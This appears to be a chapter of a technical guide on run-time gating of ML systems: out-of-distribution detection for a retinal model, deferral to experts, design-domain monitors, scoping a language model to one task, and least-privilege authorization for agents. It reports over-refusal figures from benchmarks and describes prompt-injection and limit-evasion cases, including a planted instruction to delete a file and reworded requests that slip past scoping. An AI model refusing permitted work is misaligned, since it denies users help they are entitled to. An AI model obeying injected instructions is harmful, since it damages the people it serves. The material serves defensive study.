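Rules and quality checks can still pass a sharp photograph, from the right camera, of an eye disease that the training data never contained. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs statistically:

1. A program calculates a score for how unusual the input is.
2. The developer runs the program on held-back photographs that belong to the context and chooses a threshold, for example the score that 95% of them fall below.
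3. In use, any photograph above the threshold goes to a fallback, such as a specialist.

The simplest score comes from the model's own confidence, and an input counts as unusual if that confidence is low. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class. It then applies softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the model's confidence.

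Softmax can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an ordinary retinal photograph gets a raw score of 10 for one grade and 6 for each of the other four, while a photograph of a teapot gets 4 for one grade and 0 for each of the others. The model is 93% confident in both cases, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. An energy score, which Hodge and colleagues describe in their survey, uses the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. That logarithm is about 10.1 for the retina and 4.1 for the teapot, so a threshold of 7 would separate them. The threshold would miss a teapot that happened to produce large raw scores.

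Distance scores use the model's internal features, the numbers that a network computes just before its raw scores. The developer averages the features of the training photographs for each grade, then measures how far a new photograph lies from the nearest average. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature usually varies. Suppose one feature usually varies by 1 and an unrelated one by 10. A photograph that is 5 away from the average on both is very unusual in the first feature and ordinary in the second.

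Distance scores can miss inputs from outside the context because training does little to make a network represent features its task doesn't require. A retinal model trained to find bleeding may compute much the same features for an eye with surgical scars as for an ordinary eye. Hodge and colleagues call this problem the feature gap, where two objects can differ in meaning but share a texture or shape.

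Reconstruction scores come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it. It should rebuild familiar inputs well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. The method is less accurate near the edge of the familiar data. Another approach is to train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This multiplies the computation required and misses mistakes that all the models share. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical use at run time.

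Developers can also train a detector on labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. Such detectors tend to do better than those that learn without labels, but they may do badly on kinds of input they weren't trained on. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no score was best across all the data sets and models, though the model's plain confidence did best overall.

### Familiar inputs that the model gets wrong

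A model can fail on an input that resembles its training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign that the training data did contain. A run-time check that compares inputs with the training data would probably accept that last sign, because it resembles the training images.

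Boumeshed and colleagues' model classified many diseased eyes as healthy with high confidence, so a gate based on confidence would likewise have accepted them.

Conversely, an unfamiliar input may be harmless. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions from pictures of buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its network may become very uncertain, even though the ceiling's colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. A useful detector would ignore the ceiling and react to an unfamiliar obstacle, so it has to take the robot's task into account.

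### Why detection is not always learnable

Better scores can't remove all of these errors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied detectors that learn only from examples inside the context. They called detection learnable if some method, given enough examples, can perform arbitrarily close to the best detector in its family, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

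Researchers have proved that, in general, a detector can't learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from training data that contain only familiar ones if the two kinds overlap. For example, a slightly blurred photograph might equally well show an eligible patient's eye or an eye after surgery. Whether the detector should reject it depends on how many operated eyes the clinic sees, which can't be learned from training data that contain none. Two clinics with identical training data may therefore need opposite decisions, and a method that learns only from that data can't make the right decision for both.

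Even when the two kinds of input don't overlap, there are situations in which every method fails if the range of possible inputs is infinite and the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension). Fang and colleagues also found conditions that make detection learnable, such as a finite set of possible inputs, no overlap, and a sufficiently rich family of detectors.

A developer therefore has to make assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. If the developer tests the retinal detector on teapots and cats, a high score is little evidence that it will flag operated eyes. Hodge and colleagues describe the gap between detectors' performance on obviously foreign inputs and on near misses as an open problem.

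### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a screening service receives 10,000 photographs a day, and 2% of them are outside the intended context. Its detector catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the context | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Inside the context | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are real. If a specialist spends three minutes on each flag, the service needs about 33 hours of specialist time a day, mostly to look at photographs the model could have graded. The detector is still useful because it cuts the share of outside photographs among those the model grades from 2% to 0.2%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 1.8%.

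The result depends on how common outside inputs are. If they made up 0.2% of the photographs, the same detector would flag 517 a day, and only 18 of those flags would be correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of inside and outside photographs, about 95% of its flags would be correct, so a hospital that relied only on that test would badly underestimate the work of checking flags.

An AUROC for the detector has a similar drawback because it averages over all thresholds, and the service will use only one. Hodge and colleagues argue that in safety-critical uses a low rate of missed inputs matters more than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. They recommend requiring a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate.

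### Coverage and selective risk

A gate can also decline inputs that belong to the context but are too difficult for the model. Coverage is then the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs.

The table shows an invented test of 1,000 photographs. With no gate, the model makes 70 errors. The developer then tries three confidence thresholds, and for each one the model declines every photograph with a confidence score below it.

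| Lowest confidence accepted | Photographs answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 70 | 100% | 7.0% |
| 0.60 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 26 | 85% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |

Raising the threshold lowers the risk, but each step declines more photographs per error avoided. The first threshold avoids 20 errors by declining 50 photographs. Moving from 0.80 to 0.95 avoids another 20 errors but declines 250 more photographs. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on who receives the declined photographs and how harmful the errors are. In Thailand, a patient whose photograph is declined could lose a day's work.

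Raising the confidence threshold lowers the error rate only if the model's errors tend to have low confidence. Otherwise, it reduces coverage without lowering the error rate. The developer should calculate coverage separately for each group of patients. If cataracts make older patients' photographs cloudy, an overall coverage of 85% could mean 95% for younger patients and 60% for older ones.

### Deferring to a human expert

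A confidence threshold ignores how well the person who receives the case will do. Learning to defer includes that person in the decision. The system estimates the chance that the model is wrong and the chance that the expert is wrong on the same input, and passes the case on if

chance that the expert is wrong + cost of asking < chance that the model is wrong.

The penalty for deferring puts the specialist's time on the same scale as errors. Suppose the penalty is 0.02. On a hazy photograph, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the specialist 22%, so the system uses the model's answer. On a clear photograph with an unusual lesion, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and the specialist 1%, so the system defers to the specialist. If the model's confidence matched its accuracy, a rule that deferred whenever confidence was below 85% would make the opposite choice both times.

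To train such a system, the developer needs cases labelled with both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training can then penalise the errors of whichever one decides each case, the model or the expert. The model can become better at cases the expert finds difficult and worse at those the expert will handle anyway, so nobody should later run it without the expert.

The choice of expert can affect when a system should defer. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Thai regional graders caught 73% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy overall, but individual graders ranged from 41% to 91%. The algorithm caught 97%. The graders were slightly better at clearing patients without such disease, correctly clearing 98.0% against the algorithm's 95.6%. If a system learned when to defer using the best grader's decisions, it would send the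 wrong cases to the worst grader. The expert is therefore part of the intended context, and a clinic that changes its staff should check the deferral rule again.

### Monitoring the domain of a drone or a car

Torens, Schirmer and Durak, in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, use the limits of each component's design domain to choose between components during the automatic landing of an air taxi or cargo drone. Their aircraft has two instruments for measuring its height, with different limits:

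| | Laser altimeter | GPS-based altimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 30 metres | 15 to 1,000 metres |
| Speed | Up to 15 metres per second | Up to 10 metres per second |
| Battery | Above 40% | Above 20% |
| Change in angle | Up to 5 degrees | Up to 5 degrees |

Between 15 and 30 metres, the aircraft can use either instrument if the other conditions hold. At 50 metres and 12 metres per second, neither instrument is valid, and the aircraft needs an emergency procedure.

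The monitor has to look ahead, because an instrument that is off can't supply a reading. At each step, a program lists every state the aircraft could reach next and switches on the smallest set of components that covers them all. The same method can switch between two image models for detecting people, one for low altitudes and one for high. If any valid components exist for the next state, at least one will be on. This guarantee assumes that components start instantly, that the list of reachable states is complete, and that each model works everywhere inside its written limits. Ryan and McDermid's argument about learned domains gives reason to doubt the last assumption for image models.

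Some conditions on the road are harder to measure directly. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that learns to predict from a series of observations whether a system is about to leave its domain, with automated driving as the case study. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun uses earlier test results on the probability of failure to improve the warnings. Speed matters for any such monitor because a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres during a half-second delay. Yet Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer that consider the worst case.

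A monitor can also compare a week's inputs with the test data, which may reveal a change that no single input would. Xi and Golden report that Google's mammography model processed 9,266 cases at 12 London sites without affecting patients' care. The researchers found a shift between the historical training data and current clinical images. They tracked how often the model recommended recalling a patient and adjusted its thresholds during the study.

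### Detection as safety evidence

Hodge and colleagues expect detection to be a vital part of the protective checks around autonomous systems, but conclude that significant challenges remain before anyone can guarantee safety in open environments. They criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that performs correctly 99% of the time can still cause a serious accident in the remaining 1%.

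For this reason, a detector's score is only a small part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The developer must also show what the vehicle does after a missed input or a false alarm. Hodge and colleagues found that most research examines a detector's effect on the learned component but not on the whole system. They also found little work on verifying detectors in safety-critical fields and a lack of standard tests outside image analysis. Many of the detectors are themselves neural networks, which lack the theoretical performance guarantees that certification requires.

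They recommend monitoring the sensors, the surroundings and the model's outputs as well as its inputs. They also recommend using detection before release to find gaps in the data. For example, if the retinal detector flags many photographs that satisfy every row of the specification, the developer can collect more such photographs or narrow the specification before a clinic uses the model.

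## Keeping a general language model to one task

The retinal model can only grade photographs, so its gate only has to check photographs. A general language model can do thousands of tasks, but the telephone company wants it to do just one. Scoping means making the model answer requests within that task and refuse the rest.

Keeping a general model to one task is hard because developers train it to help with almost anything. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a request for a poem isn't dangerous, so that training doesn't teach the model to decline it. The company can list the questions its assistant should answer, but not everything else that customers might type. The boundary is also hard to describe. "Why is my phone bill higher this month?" belongs to the task, while "Can I deduct my phone bill from my taxes?" uses several of the same words but asks for tax advice.

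### Instructions and topic classifiers

The easiest method is a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before every conversation. The developer might use it to name the permitted task and instruct the model to answer any other request with a fixed refusal. The developer can change the prompt in minutes. But the model receives the prompt and the customer's message as one stream of text, so the prompt makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee it.

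A separate topic classifier can check each message before it reaches the language model. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, describes a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that includes topical guardrails of this kind. Before launch, though, a developer has no real customer messages on which to train a classifier. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, got around this with synthetic messages:

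1. They wrote down what counts as off-topic, including awkward cases such as very short or multilingual messages.
2. They had GPT-4o, a general language model, generate more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, with a balance of on-topic and off-topic messages.
3. They trained small classifiers on part of this collection to decide whether a message is relevant to its system prompt.

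On 17,201 held-out pairs, the best classifier tested caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o, given only an instruction to refuse, caught 97%, and 94% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. The difference matters for a billing assistant because most of its customers will ask about bills. If half of the test messages were off-topic, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic ones and GPT-4o about 6%. At those rates, on a day with 9,500 billing questions, the classifier would wrongly reject about 95 and GPT-4o almost 590.

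The classifiers did about as well on messages written by other language models, but none of these came from real customers. The researchers also tested harmful requests from three outside collections, pairing each with an unrelated system prompt. The classifier that did best on the synthetic messages caught 74% to 83% of these requests, while a second design that did slightly worse on the synthetic messages caught 86% to 99%. A company choosing between them on synthetic data alone would therefore have picked the one that missed more harmful requests.

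Some assistants have to sort requests into many narrow categories as well as reject irrelevant ones. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a classifier proposes the three most likely categories, and a language model with 8 billion parameters picks one or marks the request as out of scope. The developer can train the language model without real out-of-scope requests by pairing an in-scope request with three wrong categories and labeling the combination out of scope.

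### The IBM comparison

What appears to be the first systematic comparison of scoping methods came from IBM Research. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested a system prompt against four methods that involve training:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on example requests with the desired replies. For permitted tasks the reply is a correct answer, and for everything else it is "I cannot answer that."
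- Preference training, here a method called direct preference optimization, gives the model two replies to each request. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. For an irrelevant request, the refusal is the better reply.
- A probe leaves the language model unchanged. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request, and decides whether to accept the request.
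- Circuit breakers change the activations themselves. Other researchers developed the method to stop models from producing dangerous text, and the IBM team adapted it to irrelevant requests.

Let *a* be the model's activations for a request before circuit-breaker training and *b* its activations afterwards. For a permitted request, training minimises the squared distance between *a* and *b*, so the model should answer as it did before. For an irrelevant request, training minimises max(0, cos(*a*, *b*)). The cosine is 1 when *a* and *b* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the activations away from the direction that would have led to an answer. The model then often produces nonsense. In one example, it repeated the word "TV" when asked for a letter to a younger self. A company using this method would need to detect such output and replace it with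 a polite refusal.

The researchers took most of their requests from a public collection of language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarizing news and computing the output of a described function. They usually trained on 2,048 permitted and 2,048 irrelevant requests, then tested the model on kinds of irrelevant request that were not in the training data. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Mistral, IBM and Meta.

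The table gives results for the Mistral model in two experiments. In one, the model had to accept six kinds of text task and refuse mathematics and program execution. In the other, it had to do the reverse.

| Method | Text tasks permitted: wrongly refused | Text tasks permitted: unseen irrelevant kinds refused | Maths and programs permitted: wrongly refused | Maths and programs permitted: unseen irrelevant kinds refused |
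|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

The system prompt let through more than half of the unseen requests in both experiments. Supervised fine-tuning did even worse when text tasks were permitted, although it refused 95% of new requests involving mathematics or program execution, the two kinds in its refusal examples. The model had probably learned to recognize those two kinds rather than everything outside its task.

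That would also explain why variety in the refusal examples matters so much. In other experiments, with sentiment analysis as the permitted task, Yunis and colleagues kept the number of refusal examples fixed but drew them from an increasing number of request types. Circuit breakers did relatively well with few types, but fine-tuning became much stronger as the number of types grew. When a model must refuse summaries, stories, dialogues and insults, the simplest pattern that fits all the examples may be that none of them is the permitted task. Circuit breakers have to change the direction of the activations for every type of irrelevant request at once, and Yunis and colleagues suggest that this is easier with fewer types.

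They advise using fine-tuning or a probe when varied refusal examples are available, and circuit breakers when they are not. This rule is only approximate, as the table shows. When mathematics and programs were permitted, the refusal examples covered six kinds of request, yet circuit breakers refused 96% of the unseen requests and fine-tuning only 52%. However, fine-tuning raised the quality score on the permitted text tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, while circuit breakers left it at 0.25. The telephone company might therefore fine-tune its model to improve the billing answers and add a probe to catch irrelevant requests.

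The company's refusal examples should include near misses, such as questions about network coverage or another company's bill, as well as requests for poems and recipes. Yunis and colleagues found that a model could learn a limit as narrow as summarizing only news. All the methods they tested could reject other kinds of summary when the training data included examples of them. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

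The system prompt and fine-tuning did poorly against deliberate attempts to get around the limits. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but the researchers judged none of the methods close to perfect. Circuit breakers were also hard to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps could change the results sharply. The models tested were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

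### How well instructions hold

Many companies use a large model through a supplier and cannot retrain it or read its activations, so they depend mainly on instructions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well instructions alone keep a model to its task. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each prompt gave the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, and a standard reply to off-topic requests. They then tested 20 open models (which anyone can download) and six closed ones with these prompts.

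Each assistant received questions of three types:

- In-scope questions, 50 for each assistant. A language model wrote them, and three people had to agree that each one belonged to the task.
- Plain off-topic questions, 3,351 in all, from a public multiple-choice exam on academic subjects.
- Reworded off-topic questions. Another language model rewrote the exam questions so that they looked like requests for that assistant's task but still asked for the same information. An automatic check found the content unchanged in 98.6% of cases.

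The team also tested the open models in Chinese and Hindi. The figures here are for English.

The benchmark's score combines the share of in-scope questions a model accepts with the share of off-topic questions it refuses. Qwen-3 235B, a large open model from Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of the in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the reworded ones. The average refusal rate is

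(99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01.

The score is the harmonic mean of acceptance and refusal:

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

An ordinary average of the two rates would be 81.53. The harmonic mean is lower because it penalises a large gap between them. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused | Score |
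|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

Llama-3.1 8B answered almost every reworded out-of-scope question and three-quarters of the plain ones, so the system prompt barely restricted it. Claude Opus 4.1, given the same instructions, refused about 95% of both types and still accepted nearly every in-scope question. A system prompt that fails to restrict one model can therefore work well on another.

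The single score can also mislead a deployer. Mistral 24B scores higher than Qwen-3 235B, but it refused 27% of legitimate questions, against 1% for Qwen. If the telephone company receives 9,500 billing questions and 500 plain off-topic ones in a day, then at rates like these Mistral would wrongly refuse about 2,550 customers and Qwen about 90. Qwen would answer three or four off-topic questions and Mistral probably none. For a company whose customers rarely disguise their requests, Qwen is clearly the better choice. A deployer should look at the three rates separately and weight them by its own mix of messages.

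Lei and colleagues also tested what happens after a limit fails once. In an assistant for personnel questions, they let a model answer one reworded off-topic question and then asked it others. Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions in fresh conversations, but only 53.0% after answering the reworded one. Its refusal rate for reworded questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. Gemma-3 27B refused plain questions as often as before, but refused reworded ones much less often. A classifier that checks each message on its own would avoid this effect, though it might misjudge a legitimate follow-up such as "And the month before?"

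Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. When Qwen-3 32B wrote out its reasoning first, its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 96.5% to 37.9%, while the 30B version's rate rose from 81.9% to 99.5%. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to justify accepting a request, but the 30B result is hard to reconcile with that as a general rule.

A short reminder of the system prompt, placed after the customer's message, helped some models greatly. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of reworded questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, while lowering its acceptance of in-scope questions by only about one percentage point. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the same reminder cut acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.7% to 56.6%. Telling Flash-Lite instead to reduce the message to its simplest form before answering lowered acceptance less, to 81.9%. A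 company should therefore rerun its in-scope tests after adding even one sentence to the prompt.

### Newer models and ordinary users

The models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced the leaders. No OffTopicEval scores appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Qwen3-32B in five roles, including a tutor and a financial adviser. It focused on ordinary users, such as a student who wants the answers to an assignment due in an hour, rather than on attackers.

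In their method, one language model plays the user for eight turns, and another rejects messages that such a user wouldn't plausibly send. A planning program keeps a grid of 64 combinations of what the user wants, how the user asks, and which of the role's four rules the conversation tests. It steers new conversations towards combinations it hasn't tried. In each of 15 sets of 240 conversations, this method covered at least 89% of the grid. When the researchers just asked a language model to invent difficult users, the conversations covered 39% to 69% of the grid and revealed fewer kinds of failure.

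Failures were concentrated where the rules required the model to withhold help the user asked for. That is worrying for a billing assistant, because upset customers ask for exceptions every day. When playing a menacing game character, the two open models ignored players' signals that they felt unsafe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake and dropped the character. Because the program searches for failures, its results don't measure how often real customers would cause them. Another limitation is that a language model played the users and judged the replies.

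### Gating by internal features

Most trained methods need examples of requests to refuse, and the IBM results show that their performance depends heavily on how varied those examples are. The method in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) avoids this by learning only from in-scope text. Its gate uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often name a feature, such as "financial reporting".

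The model processes text in a series of layers, and the gate follows the active features from one layer to the next:

1. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the activations into about 16,000 features, and the gate averages each feature over the whole message.
2. The gate drops features that are active in all sorts of text, then keeps the ten strongest.
3. From in-scope messages, the gate counts how often each feature in one layer appears together with each feature in the next, and turns the counts into probabilities.
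4. For a new message, it looks up the probability of every such pair and averages the negative logarithms. A high average means that the message has produced unusual sequences of features.

For example, a pair with a probability of 0.05 in billing messages adds 3.0 to the sum before averaging, since −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. A pair that never occurred in those messages might get a small default probability of 0.0001, which adds 9.2. A message full of unfamiliar pairs therefore scores well above an ordinary billing question.

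Shaheen and Mendelson tried the gate on two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with a likelihood-ratio test, in which a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on in-scope text and measures how much more probability the copy assigns to a new message than the original does. Both methods need only in-scope data, but the gate has the practical advantages that it requires no fine-tuning and that a person can inspect the features behind a decision.

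The table gives the AUROC of each method at separating out-of-scope from in-scope text, for the 2-billion version.

| In-scope text | Out-of-scope text | Feature gate | Likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| One news topic | Three other news topics | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
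| Five kinds of request to a voice assistant | Two other kinds | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 150 specific kinds of request | Requests of no listed kind | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The feature gate was clearly better only at separating news topics, and some of its errors there are debatable. When business news was in scope, the technology stories it accepted with the most confidence were mostly about company earnings, so a human editor might have accepted them too.

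The last row is the most relevant to the telephone company, because customer-service requests are short, specific and similar to one another. To catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests, the gate would have to reject 83% of the legitimate ones. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the 150 kinds of request are narrower than the features, so different requests activate many of the same features. With the larger model, the AUROC rose to 0.84, but the gate would still reject 48% of legitimate requests. A gate that learns from in-scope data alone still needs to be tested on near misses, as do the out-of-distribution scores for images.

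Activations can also be used to produce refusals. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied older open models that answer questions about pictures, measuring how activations differ when a refusal follows the question. They then trained a small network to shift activations in that direction. In their biology tests, instructions alone produced refusals for at most 2.5% of out-of-scope questions, by human count. In a test of the method's parts, the shift by itself made a model refuse 95% of out-of-scope questions but also 97% of in-scope ones. Adding a gate that leaves activations unchanged for in-scope questions cut refusals of those questions to 0.5%, and the model still refused 95% of out-of-scope ones.

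### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, sends customers back to the telephone queue the assistant was meant to shorten. Most measurements of it concern safety training rather than scoping, but they show how hard it is to make a model refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more legitimate ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between how safely models handled harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that resembled them. The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless requests.

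Some newer models refuse far more in particular fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of runs on 12 benign prompts, each run five times. That result describes a narrow area, but for a deployer whose permitted task lies within it, the supplier's safety training can block legitimate questions even when the system prompt allows them.

Better training can reduce unwarranted refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which led to unwarranted refusals in 19.5% of cases, with a newer method, which led to them in 9.0%. Human raters put the rates at 21.5% and 10.0%. Even the lower rate would be high for a billing assistant, although these tests used requests chosen to provoke wrongful refusals.

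### Whether a harmless answer matters

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant should refuse even harmless off-topic questions if the developer told it to, because an assistant that ignores an obvious limit can't be trusted with a complicated one. On this view, exam questions are a safe way to test whether the limit holds. They are replying to the suggestion that, if over-refusal does harm, the company could let the assistant answer harmless off-topic questions, since a correct answer to a history question does the customer no damage.

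Their two-turn experiment partly supports the reply, since one harmless slip made several models much more likely to slip again. But it doesn't show that a model that answers a history question would also break a rule about refunds. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions but refused 78% of the reworded ones, so failing one test of a limit doesn't reliably predict failing even another test of the same limit. A company that cares about refund rules should test those rules directly and also limit what the assistant can do in the payment system.

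The objection is also weaker in some fields. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to configure software for clinical research. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, an answer could breach regulations or professional rules even if it is medically correct. The telephone company would face a similar problem with a question about a medicine's dose.

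The company can therefore set a different threshold for each kind of off-topic question. If a classifier gives a probability *p* that a message is off-topic, refusing is the cheaper choice when

*p* × cost of answering an off-topic message > (1 − *p*) × cost of refusing a legitimate one.

If wrongly refusing a customer costs $5 in a clerk's time and answering a request for a poem costs the company 50 cents, the company should refuse only when *p*, the probability that the message is off-topic, is above 5 / 5.50, or 91%. If answering a medical question has an expected cost of $495, it should refuse whenever *p* is above 5 / 500, or 1%. Chua and colleagues' classifier produces such a probability, and on their synthetic messages it roughly matched how often messages were off-topic. Before relying on these thresholds, the company would have to check that the probabilities are also accurate for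 its own customers' messages, where off-topic requests are probably much rarer.

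## Keeping an agent to the actions it was authorised to take

The telephone company's assistant can stay on topic and still do damage. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a $30 late fee, and the assistant sends the money to someone else's account. Every message in the conversation is about billing, so a topic classifier would accept all of them.

What the assistant does depends on what the company tells it, what it infers, and what the payment system lets it do. The company might write, "Refund late fees charged in error, up to $50." If a customer then asks it to "sort out the late fees on my account", the assistant has to infer whether that includes a fee from two years ago. The payment system may accept any refund to any customer from the assistant's login. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's ability to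 delete files from its permission to do so.

### Limits outside the model

The principle of least privilege is that a program gets only the access its task requires. Computer scientists formalised it in 1975, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). Some older systems let a program hold its own credentials, such as passwords and keys, and pass narrower ones to its helpers. The paper argues that developers can't trust a language-model agent to do this, so a separate service has to decide what access each task gets.

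*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, applies least privilege at five levels. For the billing assistant, they could mean:

- Tools: the assistant has a billing tool and a refund tool, but no tool for changing a phone plan.
- Steps: it can call the refund tool only when the current step requires a refund.
- Arguments: the refund tool accepts only certain accounts and amounts.
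- Data: the billing tool returns dates and charges but hides the card number.
- Delegation: if the assistant asks a second agent to read a long bill, that agent gets no access to refunds.

An agent that writes and runs code also needs a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. Developers can restrict its commands with a denylist of forbidden ones or an allowlist of permitted ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including a test of 1,709 denylists from the code-sharing site GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. An allowlist is safer because it also blocks commands the developer never thought of, although the agent may need some of them.

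Credentials can also remain valid after the agent no longer needs them. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that issues a time-limited credential for each subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends. Another precaution is to keep credentials out of the text the model processes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design in which the agent names the service it wants, and a vault makes the authenticated call without giving the agent a reusable credential. The test covered one product in the authors' own account. A vault can stop the model from leaking a password, but it can't determine whether a refund is justified.

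### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer signs in to account 1042 and says the company charged her a $30 late fee although she had paid on time.

1. A server creates a credential for this conversation. It lets the assistant read account 1042 and refund charges on it, and it expires after 15 minutes. The server takes the account number from the sign-in, so nothing the customer or the model writes can change it.
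2. The assistant calls the billing tool and finds the fee.
3. The assistant requests a $30 refund of that fee.
4. The payment system checks the account, the amount and its record of earlier refunds. It also checks the day's total against a spending cap of $1,000. Without that cap, a limit of $50 per refund would still allow 100 refunds totalling $5,000.
5. If every check passes, the vault supplies the payment credential, and the system sends the money and records the request.

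The table shows which check would stop each of several mistakes.

| Mistaken request | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| $30 to account 1024 | The credential covers only account 1042 |
| $300 to account 1042 | The limit of $50 per refund |
| The same $30 a second time | The record of earlier refunds |
| Small refunds to hundreds of customers | The daily spending cap |
| $30 for a fee the customer really owed | None |

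In the last row, the assistant took an action the system allows, but its decision was wrong. The company could add a rule that compares the payment date with the due date, but a person would still have to handle a dispute over a promise made by telephone.

### Identical requests under different credentials

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested the effect of a restricted credential after a model has chosen a wrong action. His 128 scenarios cover files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, a user gives the model an ordinary task, and the model retrieves content in which an attacker has planted an instruction, an attack called indirect prompt injection. For example, the user asks for a summary of a file, and the planted instruction is to delete the file.

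The model then made one request. Hagverdiyev saved it and submitted identical copies under four kinds of credential, resetting the service each time. If the model had made a new request for each credential, one might have been tested with a deletion and another with a harmless read.

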